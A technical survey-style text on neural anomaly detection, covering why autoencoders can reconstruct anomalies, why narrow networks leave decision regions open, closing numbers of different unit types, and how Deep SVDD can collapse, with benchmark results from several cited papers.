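A linear model may have no code width that lets it rebuild all the normal data without also rebuilding some anomalies. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trace this to normal data that consist of several groups. Suppose the normal data are three-dimensional, with half on the first axis and half on the second. A linear model with one number in its code can't rebuild both halves. A model with two numbers can, but it also rebuilds every other point in the plane through the two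 axes, such as (5, 5, 0), which is on neither axis. It would still catch (0, 0, 5), because that point is outside the plane.

In a toy experiment of this type, a linear model had an AUC of 0.42 when it compressed inputs to one number and 0.46 when it compressed them to two. A ReLU autoencoder that compressed inputs to two numbers reached 1.00, because it could fit the two groups of data without also fitting the space between them. Nonlinearity can therefore tighten the boundary as well as leave it open.

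On real data, changing the width of the bottleneck helps in some cases and not in others. With the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal and the other seven as abnormal, Yamaç and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.893 by widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine. But width made no difference in a search for signs of dark matter at the Large Hadron Collider. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes an autoencoder trained on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles, from the decay of top quarks. It had to flag jets that contained invisible dark matter particles. With eight features per jet and a bottleneck of six nodes, the AUC ended up close to 0.5, and bottlenecks of five, four, three and two nodes gave similar results.

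The AUC improved early in training, then fell as the network got better at reconstructing normal jets. An engineer with only normal data would naturally keep the version with the lowest error on held-out examples, which in this case was no better than guessing.

### Simple anomalies are easy to rebuild

The CMS physicists call this failure outlier reconstruction. One well-known form is complexity bias, where the anomalies are simpler than the normal data and so easier to compress.

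Reconstruction scores can fail badly on blurred images. Yamaç and colleagues tested the ready-made variational autoencoder (VAE) from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A VAE is an autoencoder whose training also pushes the codes towards a simple distribution, and this one compresses images heavily. The researchers measured its reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher number means a smaller error. The VAE scored 27.6 decibels on sharp video frames and 37.0 on heavily blurred versions of them, so its squared error was almost nine times smaller on the blurred frames. The AUC was 0.03, which means the detector almost always ranked blurred frames as more normal than sharp ones.

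A plain autoencoder with a much wider code, three quarters the size of the image, had the opposite problem. It rebuilt sharp and blurred frames almost equally well, at 63.0 and 62.7 decibels, and its AUC was 0.57. Across 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images, the plain autoencoder averaged 0.50 and the VAE 0.45. (The VAE had not been trained on the same photographs, so this isn't a clean test of width alone.)

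### Searching for inputs with almost no error

To look for failures, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with only two numbers in the code, too few to allow simple copying. They then decoded each code in a grid into an artificial image and ran that image back through the autoencoder.

One of these images had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. It shared some features with the training digits but didn't look like any of them. An autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1 produced a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

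These images are clear counterexamples to the assumption, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. They came out of the decoder, so the network can produce them by construction, which gives them an advantage over any real photograph or scan. The failures depended on the digits chosen and the random starting weights. Some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that an autoencoder may appear to work well, but that there is no way to tell from normal data whether it will fail later.

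### A case where the assumption holds

Reconstruction error detected unusual exoplanet atmospheres well in simulated light spectra with little measurement noise, but less well as the noise increased. In *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning*, Roman, Panek and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on atmospheres with almost no carbon dioxide and tested whether it could detect atmospheres rich in it. The encoder reduced each spectrum from 52 values to eight. The AUC was 0.998 at 10 parts per million of noise, 0.957 at 20, 0.893 at 30 and 0.791 at 50.

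Noise probably makes anomalies harder to detect because it can't be compressed. Even a normal spectrum has a sizeable reconstruction error when it is noisy, which can hide the extra error from the carbon dioxide.

Scores based on the codes were more robust to noise. When Roman and colleagues measured the distance from a code to the nearest of ten cluster centres, the AUC was 0.996 at the lowest noise level and 0.954 at the highest. At the highest level, a one-class SVM scored 0.878 on the codes and 0.824 on the raw spectra. This was a fairly favourable test, with one kind of anomaly and no borderline cases, since the dataset left out atmospheres with intermediate amounts of carbon dioxide. Bouman and Heskes warn that an anomaly can have nearly the same code as normal data. The point (0, 3) in the PCA example was such an anomaly.

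### Reconstruction error compared with energy

Another option is to score the whole combination of features with an energy-based model, which assigns each input a single number, its energy. Training makes this energy low for typical inputs. In *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Niimi (2026) compared the energy of a deep Boltzmann machine, a neural network design from 2009, with eight other scores on two datasets, repeating every test with 20 random seeds.

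The first dataset describes 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank. The 11.7% who accepted a term deposit offer count as abnormal. The second contains 74,826 network connections, of which 10% are denial-of-service attacks. These percentages are also the chance levels for AUPR.

| Score | Bank: AUC | Bank: AUPR | Network: AUC | Network: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine energy | 0.713 | 0.275 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
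| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.275 | 0.993 | 0.960 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.685 | 0.252 | 0.984 | 0.881 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.659 | 0.205 | 0.767 | 0.266 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.650 | 0.247 | 0.940 | 0.590 |
| COPOD | 0.637 | 0.189 | 0.963 | 0.741 |
| ECOD | 0.637 | 0.189 | 0.970 | 0.783 |
| Isolation forest | 0.617 | 0.164 | 0.964 | 0.702 |
| One-class SVM | 0.607 | 0.178 | 0.983 | 0.960 |

The local outlier factor compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. COPOD and ECOD score an input by how extreme its individual feature values are.

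The autoencoder ranked first on the bank data and second on the network data, though its lead over the energy score on the bank data was within the noise. So reconstruction error can still be a reasonable baseline on ordinary tabular data, despite the failures described above. The one-class SVM, the isolation forest and the other non-neural methods were at a disadvantage because they were trained on 8,000 examples each, while the neural networks had the full training set. Niimi also scored the entire dataset, including the normal examples used for training, so the results don't measure false alarms on new data.

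The test could not reveal an open region either, because Niimi sorted each numerical feature into about five bins before training. An extremely large value therefore gets the same representation as any other value in the top bin.

Averaging the autoencoder's ranking with the Boltzmann machine's energy ranking raised the AUC to 0.745 on the bank data and 0.995 on the network data. Averaging it with any of the other seven baselines lowered the AUC. Niimi attributes this to energy depending on how features combine, whereas reconstruction error sums the errors of individual features. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the Boltzmann machine was also the strongest of the methods paired with the autoencoder on both datasets. On the network data, the Boltzmann machine's reconstruction error also improved the autoencoder's ranking as much as its energy did.

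### Pushing reconstructions away from damaged inputs

Many repairs give the network some reason not to rebuild abnormal inputs. Yamaç and colleagues do this by damaging normal examples. If $x$ is a normal example, $\tilde x$ a damaged copy and $\hat x$ the network's reconstruction of the damaged copy, they add this term to the ordinary loss:

$$d(\hat x,x)+\max\{0,\;\alpha\,d(\tilde x,x)-d(\hat x,\tilde x)\}$$

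Here $d$ is a distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean original, and the second pushes it away from the damaged input until the gap is at least $\alpha$ times the size of the damage. With $\alpha=0$, only the first term remains, which gives the older denoising autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, using the same loss, to remove abnormal inputs that the first still rebuilds.

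The table gives average AUCs on four image benchmarks under the one-versus-rest protocol. The last column gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a small set of heart recordings.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Arrhythmia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.913 | – | – | – | 0.452 |
| Isolation forest | 0.923 | – | 0.555 | – | 0.530 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | – | 0.648 | – | 0.348 |
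| Variational autoencoder | 0.970 | – | 0.583 | – | – |
| Memory autoencoder | 0.952 | – | 0.585 | – | 0.511 |
| GeoTrans | – | 0.935 | – | 0.787 | – |
| ARNet | – | 0.939 | – | 0.788 | – |
| TOLL | 0.984 | 0.932 | 0.696 | 0.676 | 0.600 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.947 | 0.916 | 0.690 | 0.654 | 0.608 |
| Push and pull | 0.994 | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| Push and pull, two stages | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.717 | 0.689 | 0.708 |

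The memory autoencoder rebuilds inputs from stored normal patterns, and TOLL is an autoencoder that also keeps its codes small. GeoTrans learns to recognize which geometric transformation was applied to an image, and ARNet learns to restore attributes removed from an image.

The last three rows are the fairest comparison because they share the same basic network and data. Push and pull beats the plain autoencoder on every dataset. Much of the gain on MNIST comes from the pull, because a version with $\alpha=0$ already scored 0.985. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same version scored only 0.693, so most of the gain comes from the push. On CIFAR-100, both push-and-pull versions remain well behind GeoTrans and ARNet.

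Yamaç and colleagues used validation data that included anomalies to choose which stage of training to keep for all three autoencoders. Detection can get worse while reconstruction improves, as in the CMS results. Labelled anomalies make it possible to stop training before that happens, but a true one-class problem has none.

The method did much better on the damaged photographs, raising the average AUC from 0.50 to 0.93, and to 0.94 with the second stage. The gains extended to rain and underwater scenes, even though training had included blur and noise but neither of these. However, the clean images in the rain and underwater tests came from a different, higher-resolution collection, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the damaged ones.

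A method can do well on average and still miss nearly all anomalies of one type. With the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal, the two-stage method's reconstruction score caught 97% of the 2s but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. Adding a second score, based on how much the second stage changed the code, raised the share caught to 60% for the 1s but only 13% for the 9s, at a false alarm rate of about 5%.

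The theoretical guarantee for push and pull holds only near the damaged examples. If the damage moves points by one or two units, the guarantee does not cover the point (100, 0).

### Turning the error into a probability

A normalized autoencoder, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses distant points more directly. It treats the reconstruction error $E(x)$ as an energy and defines a probability density:

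$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{\int e^{-E(u)}\,du}$$

Training makes the normal data as probable as possible. The total probability is 1, so low error in places without data takes probability away from the normal data. The endless strip from the PCA example would make the normalizing integral infinite, so in principle a normalized model can't have such a strip.

The integral is too hard to compute, so training relies on samples. It uses a random walk to search for inputs that the network reconstructs well, then raises the error on those inputs while lowering it on the normal data. When the CMS Collaboration tried this on the jets, both errors eventually grew without limit. A modified loss fixed that, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the AUC began to fall again, even though the average errors on real and sampled jets still matched.

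The physicists found that the Wasserstein distance between the sampled points and the normal data rose just as the AUC fell. This distance measures how far the sampled points would have to move to match the normal data, so it can warn of a falling AUC without using any anomalies. They then trained the network to minimize this distance directly. The resulting detector was stable and matched or outperformed the normalized autoencoder across the simulated dark matter signals. It also worked without a bottleneck.

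Training can take up to ten times as long as for the normalized autoencoder, although scoring new inputs is no slower. The number of features is a bigger obstacle. With $d$ features and $n$ samples, the error in estimating the distance can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error with eight features takes 256 times as many samples, and an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels. The physicists suggest an approximation that avoids this problem, but they didn't test it.

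*OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) instead uses a one-class SVM to shape the codes, on the grounds that reconstruction error alone doesn't define a coherent boundary.

Whichever repair they choose, users can search the trained network for areas of low error that lie away from the normal data, as Bouman and Heskes recommend. If the code has only two numbers, searching a grid of their values is enough. For longer codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest using an optimizer to look for decoded inputs with a low error. The search needs no real anomalies, but a person has to judge whether the inputs it finds are anomalous. For example, the decoded image from one apparent gap at the edge of the 1s was a slanted 1, which the detector was right to accept.

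## Why neural networks leave decision regions open

A neural network can also output an anomaly score directly if it is trained on normal data and contrasting examples, such as a few known faults. Suppose the normal data fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and all the known faults lie near (5, 0). The vertical line through (3, 0) separates the two groups perfectly. Training counts errors only on the examples, so once every example is on the correct side, nothing in training forces the line to bend around the disc, and the detector accepts even points far from the normal data, such as (−1000, 0).

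If the training data included faults on all sides of the disc, training would favor a boundary that surrounds it. But some networks can't form a closed boundary, whatever data they are trained on.

### Too few hidden units

Gori and Scarselli (1998), in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, proved that a network of sigmoid units can't draw a closed boundary around a typical cluster if it has no more hidden units than inputs. The reason is easiest to see with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the results:

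$$s(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Suppose a network has $n$ inputs and at most $n$ hidden units. If there are $n$ linearly independent weight vectors $w_i$, some direction lowers $w_i\cdot x$ for every unit with a positive $a_i$ and raises it for every unit with a negative $a_i$. Moving in that direction from any accepted input never increases any term of the score, so the network accepts every point along the way, out to infinity. Otherwise, some direction is orthogonal to all the weight vectors, and moving along it doesn't change the score.

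With two inputs, one unit could reject everything to the right of $x=1$ and another everything above $y=1$. Both lines touch the disc of normal data, but the region stays open at the lower left, so the classifier still accepts (−1000, −1000). A third unit that rejects everything below the line $x+y=-1.41$ closes the region into a triangle. The triangle is still loose, with an area of 5.8 compared with 3.1 for the disc, and it accepts (1, −2.4), which is 2.6 from the disc's centre.

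A network with more hidden units than inputs can close its boundary. However, Gori and Scarselli also proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given network's boundary is closed, so no known algorithm can check this efficiently for every network. They concluded that these networks are "definitely not adequate" where reliable rejection matters, especially for verification tasks such as checking whether a signature is genuine.

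NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to check. An engineer could start from a normal input, move outwards in many random directions and see whether the score crosses the threshold in each one. This can reveal an opening but can't rule one out. In ten dimensions, a cone that extends 30 degrees from its axis contains only about one direction in 3,500, so a few hundred random directions would probably miss an opening that wide.

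### Adding layers instead of units

A network with two or more inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input can't form a closed decision boundary, however many hidden layers it has. Johnson (2018) proved this in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* and showed that such a network can't even approximate a function that has a closed boundary. The proof covers sigmoid and ReLU units, among others.

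Suppose every hidden layer has exactly $n$ units, where $n$ is the input dimension, its weight matrix is invertible, and the activation function never takes the same value twice. Each layer then sends different inputs to different outputs, so a network this narrow can bend the input space but can't fold it over to seal off a region. Together, the hidden layers map the whole input space to a blob of the same dimension, whose edge corresponds to infinity in the input space. The output unit cuts through the blob with a flat plane. This cut always reaches the blob's edge, so the corresponding boundary in the input space runs to infinity.

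Real networks may not meet these conditions, but they are always close to networks that do. Adding idle units widens the narrower layers, and a tiny change to the weights makes any square matrix invertible. ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, but giving it a very slight slope there makes every input produce a different output.

The last step is to show that functions with unbounded boundaries can't converge to one with a closed boundary. A closed boundary is always surrounded by a band where the function's score differs from the threshold by at least some fixed amount. If a network's score stays close enough to that function's score, the network's boundary can't cross the band, so part of the network's boundary would have to be closed too.

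Johnson also trained two small networks on points in the plane, with one class in the middle and the other in a ring around it. The first network had six hidden layers of two units each. Its boundary went most of the way around the middle class and left only a narrow gap, but it still extended past the edge of the plot. The second network had a single hidden layer of three units and easily learned a closed boundary, shaped like a triangle with rounded corners.

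If no hidden layer of a ReLU network is wider than the input, then at any threshold the accepted region, the rejected region and the boundary between them are each empty or unbounded. *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) gives this result, which Johnson and two other groups had proved independently.

Grigsby and Lindsey proved that, apart from exceptional cases, a network with $n$ inputs and a single hidden layer of $n+1$ ReLU units has at most one bounded piece in each of its two decision regions. If the normal data form two separate clusters, such a network can't draw a closed boundary around each.

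Narrow networks have trouble with separate clusters even if open boundaries are acceptable. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) studied networks with units such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. They showed that if no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the input, the region for each class is almost always connected. Such a detector that accepts two clusters will therefore almost always accept a continuous path of inputs between them. The width limit is exact, since the paper gives examples of networks that have disconnected regions and a layer with just one more unit than the number of inputs.

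### Which networks the theorems leave out

Many networks used in practice are too wide for these theorems to apply. A detector for eight sensor readings, for example, can easily have a hundred units in its first layer. Wide networks can approximate any continuous score over a limited range of inputs, including one with a closed and tight boundary, but training does not guarantee that they will learn such a boundary.

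The theorems also assume that each layer receives inputs only from the layer before it, and that the network's output is the score. An autoencoder doesn't fit this description because its score compares the output with the original input, so one with a narrow bottleneck can still have a closed region, as Bouman and Heskes found for sigmoid units and a single cluster.

Many inputs have a limited range. Pixel values, for example, lie between 0 and 1, so no set of images extends to infinity. For images, "open" can only mean that the accepted region reaches the edge of this range, where at least one pixel is completely black or completely white. This isn't necessarily a fault. Normal MNIST digits already lie on the edge because most of their pixels are completely black.

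### Confidence far from the data

Extra width doesn't help with a related problem in networks that sort inputs into several classes. A common way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to reject those on which such a network has low confidence. Its confidence in class $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the network's output for that class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a ReLU network of any width, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence in some class as close to 1 as desired. They needed only a mild condition, that no two classes have outputs with exactly the same slopes in any linear piece of the network.

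A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex pieces and is linear within each. A straight line outwards from the origin can't leave a convex piece and return to it, so it eventually enters one piece and stays there. From then on, every output changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing output's lead over the others keeps growing. If two outputs grow as $2t$ and $t$, the softmax confidence in the first is 73% at $t=1$ and 99.995% at $t=10$.

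A detector that accepts every input the network classifies confidently therefore has an acceptance region that is open in almost every direction. Hein and colleagues point out that rescaling the outputs before computing the confidence, a standard correction for overconfidence, can't prevent this. But if one of the classes is "abnormal", high confidence far from the data can be harmless, because the network may be confident that the input is abnormal.

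Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Most of these inputs were no longer valid images because some pixel values were out of range. Even after those values were moved back into the permitted range, the networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

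Hein and colleagues found even worse failures when they searched for small changes to noise images. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 produced images that still looked like noise but on which the networks' average confidence was 1.000. When they used confidence to tell these images from real test images, the AUC was between 0 and 0.035, so the networks almost always assigned higher confidence to the altered noise than to the real images.

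Training the networks to be unsure about noise reduced overconfidence within the valid pixel range. The share of clipped noise images with more than 95% confidence fell to zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100, to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to 50.2% for SVHN. Without clipping, scaling the images by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts. The median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

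Networks built from radial basis functions don't have this problem. Like the one-class SVM's score, their outputs are weighted sums of Gaussian kernels, so every class gets nearly the same confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues derived a distance beyond which this holds. For example, with ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and absolute weight differences that sum to at most 10 for any two classes, every confidence is within 0.01 of 0.1 once an input is more than about 2.2 from all training points.

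### Open space and closing numbers

In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues introduced the term "open space risk" for the danger that a classifier accepts unfamiliar inputs because the region it assigns to a known class extends into space where it has seen no data. They tried to reduce this risk with the one-vs-set machine, which adds a second, parallel plane to a linear SVM so that the accepted class lies between the two. The region between the planes is still unbounded in every direction parallel to them.

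Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, asked how many simple regions must overlap to form a closed one. They call the minimum the closing number and count only overlaps that have some volume. In $n$ dimensions, it depends on the type of region:

| Type of unit | What one unit accepts | Closing number | Closed region in two dimensions |
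|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | A ball around a centre | 1 | Circle |
| Equality separator | A slab around a plane | $n$ | Parallelogram |
| Half-space | Everything on one side of a plane | $n+1$ | Triangle |

An equality separator accepts an input if $|w\cdot x+b|$ is at most a margin $\epsilon$. Inside a network, Lau and colleagues use a smooth version called a bump activation, which peaks when $w\cdot x+b$ is zero and falls towards zero on both sides.

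A single ball is closed. The overlap of fewer than $n$ slabs is unbounded, because some direction is parallel to all of them. With $n$ slabs, the overlap is closed unless their weight vectors are linearly dependent, which has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution. At least $n+1$ half-spaces are needed to close a region, because a bounded solid with flat faces in $n$ dimensions has at least $n+1$ faces. Even $n+1$ half-spaces leave the region open if their faces don't point in suitable directions.

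Wendel's theorem, a 1962 result in geometric probability, shows how rarely this happens by chance. Suppose $n+1$ half-spaces all have the same normal point in their interior, and draw an arrow outwards from each face. The region is closed only if the arrows surround the origin instead of all pointing to one side. If the arrows have random directions, each could equally well have pointed the opposite way, which gives $2^{n+1}$ equally likely combinations. Exactly two of these surround the origin, so the probability is

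$$\frac{2}{2^{n+1}}=2^{-n}$$

This is one in four for $n=2$ and one in 1,024 for $n=10$.

The region is much more likely to be closed when there are more half-spaces. In ten dimensions, 20 random half-spaces enclose a region half the time, and 40 do so more than 99.9% of the time. But trained weights are not random. If all the known faults are on one side of the normal data, training can turn all the faces towards that side, and the region then stays open however many half-spaces there are.

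The closing number also doesn't measure how tight the region is. If the normal data fill a ball in ten dimensions, the smallest box that ten slabs can form around it has about 400 times the ball's volume, and the smallest region that 11 half-spaces can form around it has about 5,800 times.

Some detectors draw simple closed regions around features computed by a network. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) accepts an input if its features fall inside any of several spheres, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses boxes that span the feature values in each cluster of training data. These regions are closed in the feature space but may be open in the input space, like the infinite strip in the PCA example. Another option is to train a network with synthetic anomalies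 placed all around the normal data. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* contains a 2024 proof that a ReLU network trained this way approaches the true level set as the amount of training data grows.

### A ring with a hole in it

Lau and colleagues tested their units on points in the plane. The normal data lay on a circle of radius 1, the training anomalies on a circle of radius 2 and the test anomalies on a circle of radius 0.5. A good detector therefore had to infer that the inside of the ring was also abnormal. Three quarters of the points were normal. Each network had two hidden layers of five units, and they trained it 20 times from different starting weights. The table shows the average AUPR on the test data, for which the chance level was 0.75.

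| Output unit | Leaky ReLU hidden units | Bump hidden units | Radial hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Equality separator | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Radial | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The standard network, with leaky ReLU hidden units and a half-space output, did worse than chance, probably because it learned only that points far from the centre are abnormal. It would then rate the inner circle as more normal than the normal data.

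The experiment tests whether a region is tight, not whether it is closed. A network that accepted the whole disc inside radius 1.5 would have a closed boundary but miss every test anomaly. Five units are enough to close a region in two dimensions, so the standard network's architecture allowed a closed region.

A perfect AUPR did not guarantee a good boundary. The local outlier factor scored 1.00 on the test anomalies but only 0.84 on the training data. About half of the networks with radial hidden units and an equality-separator output separated the normal points from the test anomalies by a wide margin, but only one in 20 of the fully radial networks did.

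### Network attacks

The next test used NSL-KDD, a dataset of normal and malicious network connections. Lau and colleagues trained the neural networks on normal connections and denial-of-service attacks, then tested them on these and on three attack types absent from training. The last two rows of the table show methods they trained on normal data alone. All figures are AUPR.

| Method | Denial of service | Probing | Privilege escalation | Remote access | All attacks |
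|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 | 0.569 |
| Half-space network | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 | 0.877 |
| Equality-separator network | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 | 0.941 |
| Radial network | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.406 |
| One-class SVM | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.382 | 0.745 | 0.920 |
| Isolation forest | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.438 | 0.957 |

The equality-separator network did much better than the half-space network on remote access attacks and slightly worse on probing. Neither network could have closed its region, because both had 60 hidden units, about half the number of inputs, which left their regions open in at least half of the dimensions. The advantage of equality separators on remote access attacks therefore can't come from a closed boundary, although slabs leave less open space than half-spaces.

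The one-class SVM beat all the neural networks on the three new types of attack. This fits the theory, because the SVM's Gaussian kernel guarantees a closed region. The isolation forest's results fit less well, because its region can be open, yet it had the highest overall score and was by far the best at detecting probing. A closed region is evidently not the only thing that matters on this dataset.

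Lau and colleagues also trained the networks against random artificial anomalies, using ten times as many anomalies as training examples. The overall score fell from 0.877 to 0.845 for the half-space network and from 0.941 to 0.881 for the equality-separator network. They had warned that random anomalies are hard to sample well in high dimensions and may not resemble real ones.

### Why the most local units fail in high dimensions

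Radial units need the fewest overlaps to close a region, but the radial network scored below chance on the network attacks. It also failed on a medical dataset with only 21 features. Lau and colleagues trained on normal patients and patients with one type of thyroid disorder, then added a second type at test time. On the second type, the AUPR was 0.596 for equality separators, 0.459 for half-spaces and 0.082 for radial units. Each network had 200 hidden units, which this time was enough to close its regions.

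The likely cause is that a radial unit's output and gradient are both almost zero far from its centre. The training algorithm uses the gradient to move the centre, so if every centre starts far from the data, training can hardly move any of them. Half-spaces have less of this problem because each one responds to half of the input space.

For photographs of manufactured objects, Lau and colleagues used 1,024 features from DINOv2, an existing image model, and trained on one type of defect per object. The radial unit couldn't fit even the training data, with an AUPR below 0.55. The equality separator did better than the half-space on four of the six objects, equally well on one and slightly worse on the other. The equality separator's region was a single slab, bounded in one direction and open in the other 1,023.

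Better starting features made the radial network trainable. On the network attacks, Lau and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, then used its encoder to gather normal data inside a sphere and push known attacks outside. The radial version's overall score rose from 0.406 to 0.846, but with the same procedure half-spaces scored 0.935 and equality separators 0.952.

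## Deep SVDD: learning a sphere, and how it collapses

Lau and colleagues pulled normal data into a sphere and pushed known attacks out of it. Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, only pulls normal data in. It trains a neural network to map normal inputs to features close to a fixed point, the centre, and treats an input as abnormal if its features are far from that point. But the network can learn to map every input to the centre, including abnormal ones.

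### Two objectives and a score

Unlike kernel SVDD, Deep SVDD learns its features from the data. It also scales better to large datasets, because the computation kernel methods require grows at least with the square of the number of examples.

Let $\phi(x;W)$ be the features that a network with weights $W$ computes for input $x$, and let $c$ be the centre. The squared distance of training example $x_i$ from the centre is $d_i=\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2$. The soft-boundary objective is

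$$\min_{R,\,W}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\max(0,\;d_i-R^2)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

The first two terms are those of kernel SVDD, with the slack written out. The third, weight decay, adds up the squared weights of every layer and keeps them small. For training data that are mostly normal, Ruff and colleagues propose a simpler one-class objective without a radius:

$$\min_{W}\; \frac1n\sum_{i}d_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

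The one-class version pulls every example towards the centre, while the soft-boundary version pulls only those outside the sphere. Both use the squared distance $s(x)=\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$ as the anomaly score. The soft-boundary version has a natural threshold at $R^2$, but with the one-class version the user has to set a threshold after training, for example from the scores of held-out normal data.

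Ruff and colleagues choose the centre before training by running the network once on normal data and averaging its outputs. The centre then stays fixed. In their experiments, the network starts with the weights of an autoencoder's encoder.

The radius and the weights have very different scales, so the soft-boundary version optimizes them alternately. It trains the weights for a few passes through the data (five in the experiments) with $R$ fixed, then finds the best $R$ for the current features. Suppose five training points have squared distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 from the centre, and $\nu=0.5$. Reducing $R^2$ by one unit lowers the first term by 1 and adds 0.4 to the penalty for each point outside. This lowers the total as long as no more than two points are outside, so the best $R^2$ is 3. In general, at most a fraction $\nu$ of the training points end up outside the sphere, as in the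 kernel version.

### A perfect loss and a useless detector

If the network outputs $c$ for every input, all distances are zero and the best radius is zero. Apart from weight decay, both objectives are then zero, the lowest value possible. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. Every anomaly gets the same score as every normal input, so the AUC is 0.5. With the threshold at $R^2=0$, the detector accepts everything, so the false alarm rate on held-out normal data would be zero.

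Kernel SVDD can't collapse like this because it can only move the sphere. Deep SVDD also moves the data, so a small sphere no longer means a close fit. Ruff and colleagues identified three design features that make collapse possible.

The first cause of collapse is a movable centre. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output $c_0$ for every input. If training can also move the centre to $c_0$, the loss falls to zero. A fixed centre also fails if it equals $c_0$, which is the zero vector for a ReLU network without biases. The position of a fixed centre depends on the starting weights instead of being fitted. Ruff and colleagues got similar results with other centres, so its exact position may matter little, although training was faster and more stable with a centre near the initial outputs.

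Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, can also cause collapse. If a hidden layer's weights are all zero, its output depends only on its biases and is the same for every input. The later layers can then map that constant to any chosen $c$. Deep SVDD therefore needs a network without biases. For the same reason, an autoencoder with biases can end up reconstructing every input as the average training example.

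A bounded activation function can act as a bias term even in a network without bias terms. Suppose some pixel has a value of at least 0.1 in every normal image. A sigmoid unit with a weight of 100 on that pixel outputs more than 0.9999 for all of them, so the next layer receives a nearly constant input. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend activations that are unbounded or bounded only by zero, such as ReLU. Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023) mistakenly reverse this advice in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, writing that "activation functions should be bounded".

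The restriction rules out sigmoid and tanh units. It should also rule out the bump units from the previous section, although the proof covers only monotonic functions. With zero weights and no bias, a bump unit outputs its peak value for every input. Bump units therefore make collapse easier, even though they also make it easier to close a region.

### What a network loses without biases

Removing biases limits the network more than the other two restrictions do. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) shows that a ReLU network without biases satisfies $\phi(ax)=a\,\phi(x)$ for every positive $a$, so it can't approximate most functions, however large it is. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), the same scaling rule holds for most networks with leaky ReLU, the activation that Ruff and colleagues used.

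Given a single positive input, such a network can only multiply it by a constant. Suppose the normal readings are 1 and 4, in equal numbers, and the sphere's centre is at an output of 1. The network can't map both readings to the centre, because its output at 4 is always four times its output at 1. The best constant is 0.29, and the smallest sphere that holds both then accepts every input from 1 to 5.8, including the gap between the two readings.

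A network that is too shallow also can't represent some functions that do obey the scaling rule. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves this for recovering a vector with a single nonzero entry from a few linear measurements. A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer can't recover the vector even approximately, whatever its width.

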